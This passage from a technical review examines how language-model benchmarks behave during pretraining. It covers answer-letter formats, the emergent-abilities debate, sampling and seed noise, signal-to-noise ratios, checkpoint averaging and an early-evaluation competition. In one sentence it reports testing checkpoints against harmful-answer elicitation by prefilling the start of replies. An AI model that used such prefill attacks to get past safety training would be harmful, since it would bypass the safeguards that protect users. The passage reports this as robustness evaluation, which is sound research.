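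The next experiment shuffled the labels but left the texts in place. Probes at the end of the options still predicted the position of the chosen text but not its letter, while probes close to the answer predicted the letter but not the position. The models apparently choose an option by its content and then look up its letter.

A checkpoint that has learned to choose the right answer but not to find its letter would score at chance even on questions it can answer. This is an inference from finished models, since neither study traced both steps through pretraining.

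### The dispute over emergent abilities

The argument about sudden jumps began with comparisons of models of different sizes. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. This worried safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

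Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p. If errors are independent, an answer of L tokens is completely right with this probability:

P(whole answer right) = p^L

For a five-token answer, steady progress on single tokens looks like this:

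| Tokens right | Loss per token (nats) | Answers completely right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.39 | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |

The share of completely correct answers stays near zero until the model gets well over half its tokens right, then rises steeply, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. A small test can also hide early progress. A model that gets each token right 25% of the time gets one answer in a thousand completely right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

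Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with four GPT-3 models of different sizes. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size for answers of four or five digits, but the number of edits needed to correct the answer fell smoothly. When they tested more problems, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also reviewed published claims on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. More than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and whether the most probable option was correct. When they replaced the multiple-choice metric with a continuous one for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared.

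*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, points out that the LaMDA test covered only three tasks. It also objects to scoring answers by the number of edits needed to correct them. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that writes 2724 is one edit away from the correct answer but wrong by 7,000. People who use a calculator need the whole number to be right, so exact match measures something they care about.

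The argument also takes for granted that per-token accuracy improves smoothly. If p itself leaps, most sensible metrics will leap with it.

### Why a different metric doesn't smooth out MMLU

A letter is a single token. With L = 1 the formula gives p, so multiplying probabilities can't cause the jump on MMLU.

Each question is marked right or wrong, but the benchmark score averages over thousands of questions. If the model learned the answers one at a time, the average would rise gradually. The average rises suddenly only if the model starts getting many questions right at about the same time. Learning to connect each answer option's text with its letter would do that, because it affects every question at once.

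Researchers have tested this with the Brier score, a continuous measure of error:

Brier score = Σ (y − p)², summed over the options and averaged over the questions

Here p is the probability the model gives to an option, and y is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A model that gives each of four options 25% has a Brier score of 0.75. If it moves to 40% on the right option and 20% on each of the others, the score falls to 0.48.

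*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied this measure to intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the right letter and the Brier score all began to improve at the same point, once the pretraining loss had fallen far enough. On MMLU, at least, the model's probabilities themselves change suddenly.

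Sudden learning also occurs in tasks without answer letters. The models in *In-Context Algebra* (2025) learned to solve algebra problems in a regular sequence of stages. They learned where the equals signs and commas go, and soon afterwards that combining two elements of a group gives another element of that group. The stages appeared as drops and plateaus in the training loss, which has no threshold for counting an answer as correct.

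*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random seed. The results fell into clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average. They also clustered when measured by the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, a continuous counterpart of exact match. What looks like a threshold in model size may therefore be partly luck in which runs acquire a skill.

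### The same practice for every model

If letter scores depend on practice with the format, models that had more practice will look more capable. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. "Training on the test task" means any use of knowledge about the tests during training. For example, developers may add instructions or question-and-answer templates to the pretraining data, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark results. They can do all of this without the test questions themselves.

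They divided the models at November 2023, around the time developers began to report such practices, and fitted this equation:

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the computation used in pretraining, and c is the point on the log scale at which scores begin to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the gap between newer and older models that used the same amount of computation. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the equation again. For multiple choice the data came to about 100,000 examples from the training sets of other benchmarks, or 30 million tokens. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was about 600,000 worked examples. The sizes of the gaps, in percentage points, were:

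| Benchmark and format | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, letters | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, letters | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, letters | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K, written answers | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, answer texts | 0.8 | not tested |
| ARC-Challenge, answer texts | 0.1 | not tested |
| HellaSwag, answer texts | 1.2 | not tested |

The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, often rising from chance by ten points or more. The fine-tuning probably didn't just teach them facts that the newer models already had, because the comparison with answer texts, which involves no fine-tuning, also shows almost no gap. The newer models were better at answering with letters but apparently knew little more for the same computation.

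As a check, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models, leaving out those that used less computation than the smallest newer model. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, close to the newer models' lead. After the copies and the originals received the same further training, the gap between them fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

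The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Hundreds of thousands of worked solutions may teach a model mathematics as well as the expected answer format, and the test has no answer-text version that could separate the two effects.

OLMo-7B-0424, also known as OLMo 1.7, is one of the models whose pretraining data included instructions. The Allen Institute announced that it scored 24 points higher on MMLU than the first OLMo 7B. Gu and colleagues tested each model in the format in which it scored higher. The old model got 40.5% with answer texts and the new one got 54.4% with letters, a difference of 14 points. Most of the other ten points probably reflect the old model's trouble with letters.

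As released, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models scored higher than Meta's Llama 2 models trained with the same amount of computation, and EleutherAI's Pythia models stayed at chance on MMLU at every size. After the same fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same curve. A follow-up paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), recommends routinely fine-tuning models in this way before testing, because it brings contradictory rankings from different benchmarks into agreement.

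The point at which scores leave chance moved as well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several stages of the fine-tuning:

| Multiple-choice examples seen | Computation at which MMLU scores leave chance (operations) | Fit of a straight line on a log scale (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

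The threshold, measured by accuracy throughout, fell by a factor of 23, from about the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. Without fine-tuning, performance on MMLU still rose sharply when measured by the Brier score.

### How much is format, metric or ability?

When models answer MMLU questions by letter, the timing of the rise depends mostly on the answer format. With a little practice in the format, much smaller models begin to score above chance, and switching from letters to answer texts removes nearly nine-tenths of the gap between newer and older models. The metric contributes little here, since the rise also appears with continuous measures. But when long answers must match exactly, as with sums, the metric can account for most of the apparent jump.

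Once a model can use the format, its knowledge determines how high its letter score goes. A model can be nearly perfect on the color task and still get only about half of MMLU right. Even after 64,000 practice examples, models below a certain threshold stay at chance. They may know too little or be too small to learn the format, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Nobody has measured exactly how much of the rise within a single training run comes from learning the format and how much from gaining knowledge, and the two may not separate cleanly. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, through 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice. If a model stored each fact in one place,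 a fact it could retrieve in one format should also be retrievable in any other format it had already learned. In 48% of the cases that could test this, the model still couldn't retrieve the fact in the other format at the expected checkpoint. Stricter and looser definitions of retrieving a fact gave similar rates for this model. Facts that the model first retrieved in formats where it produces the answer usually carried over to the other formats, but transfer in the opposite direction was less common.

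So once a model learns to use letters, it may be able to give many answers it already knew, while it learns others later, one fact at a time. A developer whose checkpoint scores 25% on MMLU can run the color task on it. If that score is also near 25%, the MMLU score is almost no evidence of what the model knows, and scoring the answer texts is a better test. Once a model clearly does better with letters, developers can stop scoring the answer texts, as the Allen Institute did for MMLU in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) to save computation.

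## When is a change between two checkpoints real?

A test score becomes informative once the model can handle the test's format, but it still doesn't rise steadily. Suppose a model scores 40.0% at one checkpoint and 42.0% at the next. The model may have improved, but the test may also happen to contain questions that suit the later checkpoint, or the latest weight updates may have changed some borderline answers from wrong to right by chance. A second training run with a different random seed might show no gain. Developers need to know how large such accidental differences usually are before they act on a two-point gain.

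### Sampling error on a 1,000-question test

A test contains only some of the questions its makers could have written. If a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, its score on n of them has this standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model's true rate of correct answers is 40% and it is tested on 1,000 questions, the sample size OLMES uses for most large benchmarks, its score has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 1,000), or 1.5 points. About 95% of such tests would give a score within 3 points of the true rate. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. If two models each answer a separate set of 1,000 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a gain of 2 points is very weak evidence of a real improvement.

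Two checkpoints normally answer the same questions, which makes the comparison sharper. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons because models of similar accuracy tend to get the same questions right. Only the questions on which the checkpoints differ then matter. If b questions change from wrong to right and c change from right to wrong,

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

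Suppose 60 answers improve and 40 get worse. The gain is 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.0, which is fair evidence of a difference on this kind of question. If 160 improve and 140 get worse, the gain is still 2.0 points, but the standard error is 1.7 and chance could easily explain it.

Generated answers add prediction noise, because a model that samples its tokens at random can answer the same question differently each time. Comparing the probabilities of fixed options avoids this noise, but technical differences can still affect the results. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026), the same weights gave results that differed by up to 0.0045 bits per byte across GPU types.

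Sampling error misleads developers most when they pick the best of many checkpoints, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck and tends to fall on a second test. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a case from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, in which developers picked the best checkpoints using a test of only 36 questions. At 50% accuracy, the 95% range on such a test is about 16 points either way. When the developers retested on 500 questions, the peak scores dropped by 7 to 11 points.

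### Variation that more questions can't remove

A larger test measures one set of weights more precisely, but it doesn't show whether another run of the same recipe would have produced equally good weights. The random seed sets the initial weights and often the order of the training data, and either can change the result. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly even when only the initial weights changed, although HellaSwag accuracy was relatively stable.

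*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the effects of initial weights and data order on the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model, using five runs for each condition. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Five runs give only rough estimates, but changing either one alone seems to produce most of the variation seen when both change.

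Some runs also go unusually badly or well. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most runs followed a very similar course, but a few were clear outliers. A developer who trains each recipe only once can't tell whether a run is an outlier.

The text a model sees near the end of training also affects its scores. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three runs that continued from the same 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training, each with different text from the same source. The runs scored 64.8%, 63.1% and 63.4% on CommonsenseQA, but their averages over ten benchmarks were 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%, because chance differences on single benchmarks largely cancel in an average. But the runs shared the first 90% of training, so their spread understates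 how much full repeats would differ.

Differences between seeds can exceed the error bar that developers usually report. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between seeds was roughly twice the sampling error of a test with about 1,000 questions.

Scores also move between neighboring checkpoints of a single run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model's ARC-Challenge accuracy spanned a range of 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. Every checkpoint answered the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the movement.

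### Signal, noise and decision accuracy

Whether 1.7 points is a lot depends on how far apart the models are that the developer wants to compare. Heineman and colleagues, who work mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, therefore measured both quantities for each benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ mean score, over a group of models trained with similar computation

noise = standard deviation of one model's last n scores ÷ their mean

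signal-to-noise ratio = signal ÷ noise

Dividing by the mean puts accuracy and bits per byte on a common scale. Two invented benchmarks show how the ratio behaves:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores of five models | 38, 40, 41, 43, 48 | 60, 60.5, 61, 61.5, 62 |
| One model's last five checkpoints | 41, 43, 42, 40, 44 | 60.9, 61.1, 61.0, 60.8, 61.2 |
| Signal | 10 ÷ 42 = 0.238 | 2 ÷ 61 = 0.033 |
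| Noise | 1.58 ÷ 42 = 0.038 | 0.158 ÷ 61 = 0.0026 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 6.3 | 12.6 |

Benchmark X spreads the models five times as far apart as Y does, but Y ranks them more reliably because its scores barely change between checkpoints. Among real benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had almost the same signal in one comparison (0.056 and 0.054), but the noise was about 0.010 for CommonsenseQA and 0.004 for MMLU. MMLU's signal-to-noise ratio was therefore more than twice as high.

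This definition of noise covers only how much scores move within a run. To check whether it also indicates how much they vary between runs, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores moved more over the last checkpoints also varied more between initial weights (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). A developer can therefore identify the noisy benchmarks from a single run. But the correlation doesn't mean that these kinds of variation are equally large, so the noise figure can't replace an error bar when comparing two training recipes.

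To find out whether the ratio predicts anything useful, Heineman and colleagues used decision accuracy. A developer who has to choose between two datasets often trains a small model on each and uses the better one's data for the large model. Decision accuracy measures how often this works:

decision accuracy = pairs of datasets ranked the same way by small and large models ÷ all pairs

With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs. If the small and large models agree on 240 of them, decision accuracy is 80%. Random guessing would give 50%.

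The full study covers 465 models and 30 benchmarks in knowledge, mathematics and code. For this test, Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 datasets. The small models had 60 million to 750 million parameters, and the large ones had 1 billion. Across benchmarks, the small models' signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly with decision accuracy (R = 0.79), while signal alone and noise alone hardly correlated with it.

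The ratio leaves more than a third of the variation in decision accuracy unexplained. The signal also depends on just two models, the best and the worst, although replacing this range with a relative standard deviation made almost no difference. A larger concern is how the signal was measured for big models. Nobody trains 25 of them for a comparison, so Heineman and colleagues used public models from different developers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that such models differ in how much they have practiced test formats. A benchmark could therefore get a high signal partly because it separates models by practice.

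Ettinger and colleagues applied the method when they chose benchmarks for Olmo 3, using the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model and ten outside models. They switched from samples of 1,000 questions to full test sets where they could. They also dropped BoolQ, because models tended to swing between favoring the more common answer and the less common one. They kept CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what code will do, but left it out of the average because it would have added too much noise.

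*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) defines "signal-to-noise ratio" differently, as one model's mean score divided by its standard deviation across checkpoints. By that definition, a benchmark on which every model scores a steady 90% has a high ratio, even though it can't distinguish between the models.

### Three ways to raise the ratio

Heineman and colleagues first tried dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. They ranked the 57 subjects of MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and kept the 16 with the highest ratios. Decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points, even though the test was much shorter. They did the same with AutoBencher, a set of 33,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles. Keeping only six of its subjects raised decision accuracy by 5 points.

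Some of that gain may not carry over to new models, because they apparently chose the subjects using the same 1-billion-parameter models whose ranking they then tried to predict. They also suggest that a low ratio can reveal faulty questions, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, compared with about seven expected by chance.

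The experiments show that adding questions has limits. Most benchmarks improved as questions were added, up to about 1,000, but some gained little after that. A sample of 300 ARC-Easy questions had less checkpoint noise than all of AutoBencher.

Another remedy is to average a model's scores over its last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. Doing this for both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most single benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by less than a point, and on a few it fell. At almost any point in training, a moving average of the scores also predicted the final ranking of two models better than a single checkpoint did.

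The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with the bits per byte of the correct answer. Heineman and colleagues compared the two measures on models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score (%) | Decision accuracy, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
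| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| MBPP (code) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |

Small models solve almost none of the mathematics problems, so ranking datasets by their accuracy works about as well as guessing. Bits per byte still measures their progress, and switching to it raised decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks.

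The formula for decision accuracy uses the same measure for the small and large models, so the 90% for Minerva MATH means that a ranking of datasets by bits per byte at 150 million parameters usually matches the ranking by bits per byte at 1 billion. It doesn't directly show which dataset will produce a model that solves more problems.

### Averaging neighboring checkpoints

Averaging scores only makes the measurement steadier, but developers can also average the weights of several checkpoints to produce a new model. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested whether averaging weights reduces the fluctuations in scores. They evaluated seven models on nine kinds of task over the course of training. The models had 150 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code.

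In the 13-billion-parameter model, scores on every kind of task except machine translation kept rising and falling until the end of training. The model's answers to many questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong. The loss on single texts can also rise and fall suddenly, according to *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*.

To measure the fluctuations, Nishida and colleagues took the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next:

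mean total variation = Σ |score at checkpoint t + 1 − score at checkpoint t| ÷ number of changes

Scores of 50, 53, 51 and 54 at consecutive checkpoints change by an average of (3 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2.7 points. The researchers also calculated an instability score, which measures how much the model's outputs differ between consecutive checkpoints. It detects a change from one wrong answer to another, which accuracy can't show. They used only the last 20% of checkpoints for both measures. Neither measure fell consistently as models got larger.

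They then combined between 2 and 20 neighboring checkpoints in two ways. In checkpoint averaging, they averaged the weights and tested the resulting model. In a checkpoint ensemble, they tested each checkpoint and used the most common answer. An ensemble requires a separate run through every checkpoint and works only when there is a small, fixed set of possible answers. Both methods reduced the fluctuations, and wider windows reduced them more. For the 13-billion-parameter model, averaging the weights at one window size raised the overall score from 47.7% to 48.3% and lowered its standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.4 points.

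Nishida and colleagues explain the smoothing by noting that the score changes almost linearly with the weights if neighboring checkpoints are close enough together. A model with averaged weights then scores about the average of the separate checkpoints' scores, and a moving average can't have a larger mean total variation than the series it comes from. But this approximation doesn't explain why the score also went up, since averaging the old scores would have left them at about the same level.

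Averaging also smooths the curve partly because two successive averages of 20 checkpoints share 19 of them, so they can't differ much. The standard deviation across the last 20% of training is a better guide than the curve's smoothness. On multiple-choice tasks, it was 2.9 points without averaging and still about 2.5 with several window sizes. If each checkpoint's error were independent, averaging just two would have cut it to 2.1. Some of the remaining variation may be real progress, and some may be fluctuation that lasts longer than the gap between two checkpoints.

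To account for such lasting movement, researchers can compare two recipes at several points in training. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences of brackets helps a model learn from text. They compared runs with and without the warm-up at six checkpoints in the second half of training, and called a gain stable if its mean across those checkpoints exceeded its standard deviation. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on one data mix, the gain on HellaSwag was 3.6 points with a standard deviation of 0.2. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, it was 0.8 points with a standard deviation of 2.9, so a single checkpoint could have shown a clear gain or loss. The stability rule doesn't measure variation between seeds, so the researchers repeated one comparison with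 three seeds.

### Swings too large to be noise

All the fluctuations so far amount to a few points. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found much larger ones in Olmo 3 and in Apertus, another model family with public checkpoints. They wrote six tests in which a simple pattern, a familiar association or a first guess leads to the wrong answer:

| Test | What the prompt contains | Misleading answer | Correct answer |
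|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped Answer | Reviews with reversed labels, so that praise is "Negative", then a new positive review | Positive | Negative |
| Repetitive Answer | Algebra problems whose answer is always 83, then one with a different answer | 83 | 16 |
| Successive Answer | Subtractions and additions with the answers 1, 2, 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truthy Answer | Obviously true or false claims, then the surprising claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year | False | True |
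| Intuitive Answer | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Multi-hop Persona QA | About 90 to 100 minor facts about an unnamed historical figure, then questions such as the name of the person's doctor | None defined | Depends on identifying the person |

On the subtraction version of Successive Answer, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The test has 494 questions, so the standard error at 81% is only 1.8 points. Wen and colleagues call such reversals "mode-hopping" and found them across their tests, although the smaller Olmo 3 often kept giving the misleading answer. On the persona test, the larger model correctly named Adolf Hitler about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onward, but its accuracy on the follow-up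 questions varied between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints. The model answers only five test questions per persona, 200 times each, so a change on one question can move that accuracy by 20 points.

Wen and colleagues checked several ordinary explanations:

- **A generally unstable model.** On ten common datasets, including sentiment classification with correct labels, scores were stable over the same training run.
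- **The answer format.** For all tests except the persona questions, they compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so a failure to write a readable answer can't explain the swings.
- **The metric.** The swings remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.
- **The latest weight update.** They trained a checkpoint for one more step with its saved optimizer state. The probabilities hardly changed, even at a very high learning rate.

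The last check rules out jitter from single updates. But the checkpoints at 81% and 0% are 20 billion tokens apart, or thousands of updates, so a gradual drift could still produce the reversal. The metric check is also incomplete, because when two answers are close in probability, a moderate change in their relative odds can move most of the probability from one to the other. Plotting the log-probability margin between the answers would show whether the margin jumps or crosses zero gradually.

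Wen and colleagues also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints along the swinging curves for Successive Answer, which made the swings smaller but didn't remove them. Checkpoint averaging works well when the scores scatter around one level, because the average then estimates that level. But scores of 81%, 0% and 81.7% average 54%, which is far from all three scores, and smoothing such a curve hides the swings, which are the most important information in it.

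### Why the answers might reverse

A score can fall from 81% to 0% because all the questions contain the same misleading pattern. In every prompt of the subtraction test, subtracting gives one answer and continuing the count gives another. A slight shift in the model's preference between the two can change hundreds of answers together. The 494 questions measure that one preference precisely, but they aren't 494 independent tests of arithmetic. The same shift may have no visible effect on ordinary questions, where both approaches usually lead to the same answer.

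A checkpoint that resisted the pattern in one dataset often followed it in another, which limits how far the results generalize. In the Flipped Answer test, results on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43, and results on sentiment and on topics were almost uncorrelated. But results on paraphrases of the same reviews were closely correlated. The outcome depends on the particular task and misleading cue, and the models don't seem to switch as a whole between reasoning and copying patterns.

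Wen and colleagues suggest that a model has limited capacity, so the circuits behind general solutions compete with simpler ones learned early in training. Recent training data may then determine which prevail. As evidence, they point out that larger models give the correct answer more often and have results that agree more closely across datasets. They also continued training one checkpoint on different selections of data from the original run. Random data produced the usual swings, while data chosen to favor either the pattern or the correct answer kept the model producing whichever one it favored.

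The data experiment is evidence that recent text affects the balance, at least on the one test Wen and colleagues used to select the data, but it provides little evidence about capacity. The model recovered within about 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of the training so far, which suggests that it had kept the ability to do the sums and had only stopped using it in these prompts. Such a shift in preference could happen without a shortage of capacity. Larger models also showed no advantage over smaller ones at equal computation, although the larger models had seen less text. Wen and colleagues have since become more cautious. They wrote in a May 2026 version that the data "decides" which circuits win, and in the September paper that it "may decide".

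### A checkpoint that did better after post-training

To test whether the swings disappear in later training, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on worked mathematics problems. The checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens had done consistently well on their tests, and the one at 4.9 trillion had done badly. After fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, and the later one scored 29.8%.

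They also gave both checkpoints a more general post-training that included some safety examples. Then they tried to get harmful answers by writing the first words of a reply for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint was again more robust, by 53% to 21%. It was also more robust than the final checkpoints of pretraining and midtraining, though those did better on tasks close to the fine-tuning data.

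The GPQA result needs the same caution as any other comparison of two scores. On the main version of GPQA, which has 448 questions, a difference of 6.5 points has a standard error of about 3.1 points if the two scores are treated as independent. On the harder subset of 198 questions, which many developers use, the standard error would be about 4.7 points. The checkpoints weren't chosen using GPQA, so the gap isn't just the largest of many chance differences. But it comes from one pretraining run and one pair of checkpoints. Choosing many checkpoints in advance by the six tests, then fine-tuning each with several seeds, would give stronger evidence.

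## Which tests show progress early in training and in small models?

Developers mostly want to know whether the finished model will solve mathematics problems, write working code and answer science questions. Tests of these abilities are the least informative early in training, because a small or unfinished model gets nearly every problem wrong or does no better than guessing. Suppose one small model would solve 0.5% of school mathematics problems and another would solve 1%. On a test of 1,000 problems, they would average 5 and 10 correct answers, but the gap of 5 has a standard error of about 4, so the test can't reliably show that the second model is better.

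Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*, used models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to rate about two dozen existing benchmarks on "signal quality", a measure from 0 to 1 of how steadily scores rose over the first 200 billion training tokens. HellaSwag got 0.99, while MMLU with answer letters got 0.29, MATH (competition mathematics) 0.27 and GPQA 0.23.

HellaSwag misses much of what developers want to know. Yagoubi and colleagues trained the same small model twice, once on ordinary web pages and once on a mix of educational pages, code, mathematics and other selected sources. The two versions scored about the same on HellaSwag, but the second did clearly better on MMLU-Var. A developer using only HellaSwag would have had no reason to prefer the second mix. On SciQ, an easy science benchmark, a model can score well by copying, because the answer to 82% of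 the questions appears word for word in the accompanying passage.

The scoring method, as well as difficulty, can obscure progress, at least on multiple-choice science tests. Scoring the answer texts instead of the letters raised signal quality from 0.29 to 0.96 on MMLU and from 0.34 to 0.93 on MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions.

### A competition for early tests

The E2LM competition (short for Early Training Evaluation of Language Models) ran from June to October 2025. Its organizers, most of them at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, asked for tests of scientific knowledge that work in the first 200 billion tokens. They supplied checkpoints of six models, a deep, narrow one and a shallow, wide one at each of three sizes: 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. Participants submitted 100 to 15,000 questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Twelve teams produced at least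 one working entry, which the organizers graded by this formula:

score = 0.5 × signal quality + 0.1 × ranking consistency + 0.4 × scientific compliance

Signal quality is the average of two numbers. The first is the rank correlation between training time and score, which equals 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint (negative correlations count as 0). The second is the average absolute correlation between the series of scores and the same series shifted by one or more checkpoints, which is high when the score curve is smooth.

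For ranking consistency, the organizers noted whether the deep or the wide model led on average between 100 and 200 billion tokens. They then counted how often the same one led at later checkpoints, up to a trillion tokens. For scientific compliance, they measured how far a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the science-rich mix outscored its web-trained twin. Existing benchmarks scored as follows:

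| Benchmark | Signal quality | Ranking consistency | Scientific compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Var | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| MATH | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| MMLU, letters | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| GPQA | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Each part of the formula has a weakness. Signal quality doesn't measure how much the score rises, so a curve that goes from 25.0% to 25.9% in steps of a tenth of a point gets the highest possible value. MATH has the highest compliance in the table, although its scores are mostly noise at this stage. Yagoubi and colleagues define compliance as the difference between the two models' scores, but 1-billion-parameter models can't differ by 49 points on MATH. The scores must have been rescaled, in a way that seems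 to magnify small differences between low scores.

Developers need early results that still hold later. Ranking consistency comes closest to measuring this, but it counts for only a tenth of the total and compares only one pair of models at each size. On MMLU-Var, the model that led early also led at every later checkpoint in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter pairs, but at only 51% of later checkpoints in the 1-billion-parameter pair, perhaps because those two models were about equally good.

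### Choosing the questions on which scores rise

TII presents three winning teams. Morai, one of them, kept the MMLU-Var questions but replaced accuracy with a continuous measure:

score = ln P(correct option) − average of ln P(wrong option)

In the cable question, "television" had a log-probability of −2.9 and the wrong options had −4.0, −8.2 and −8.4, which average −6.9, so Morai's score is 4.0. Noor, another winner, used the margin over the strongest wrong option, which is 1.1 here. If "radio" rose to −2.5, it would overtake "television" and Noor's margin would turn negative, at −0.4. Morai's score would only fall to 3.5, because the desk and the compact disc player would still be very unlikely. Morai's measure therefore rewards a model for assigning low probability to absurd answers, even when it doesn't yet favor the right answer over a plausible wrong one.

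Morai then ranked the questions by how much the probability of the correct answer rose from the first checkpoint to the last, averaged over the six models, and kept the top half. The total score rose from 0.72 to 0.801.

The 0.72 already includes the new measure, which added almost nothing by itself, since plain accuracy on MMLU-Var had scored 0.717 in the organizers' own test. The filter produced the gain. Signal quality had little room left to rise, so almost all of the improvement came from compliance, which rose from 0.4 to 0.6 and, with a weight of 0.4, added 0.08 points to the total.

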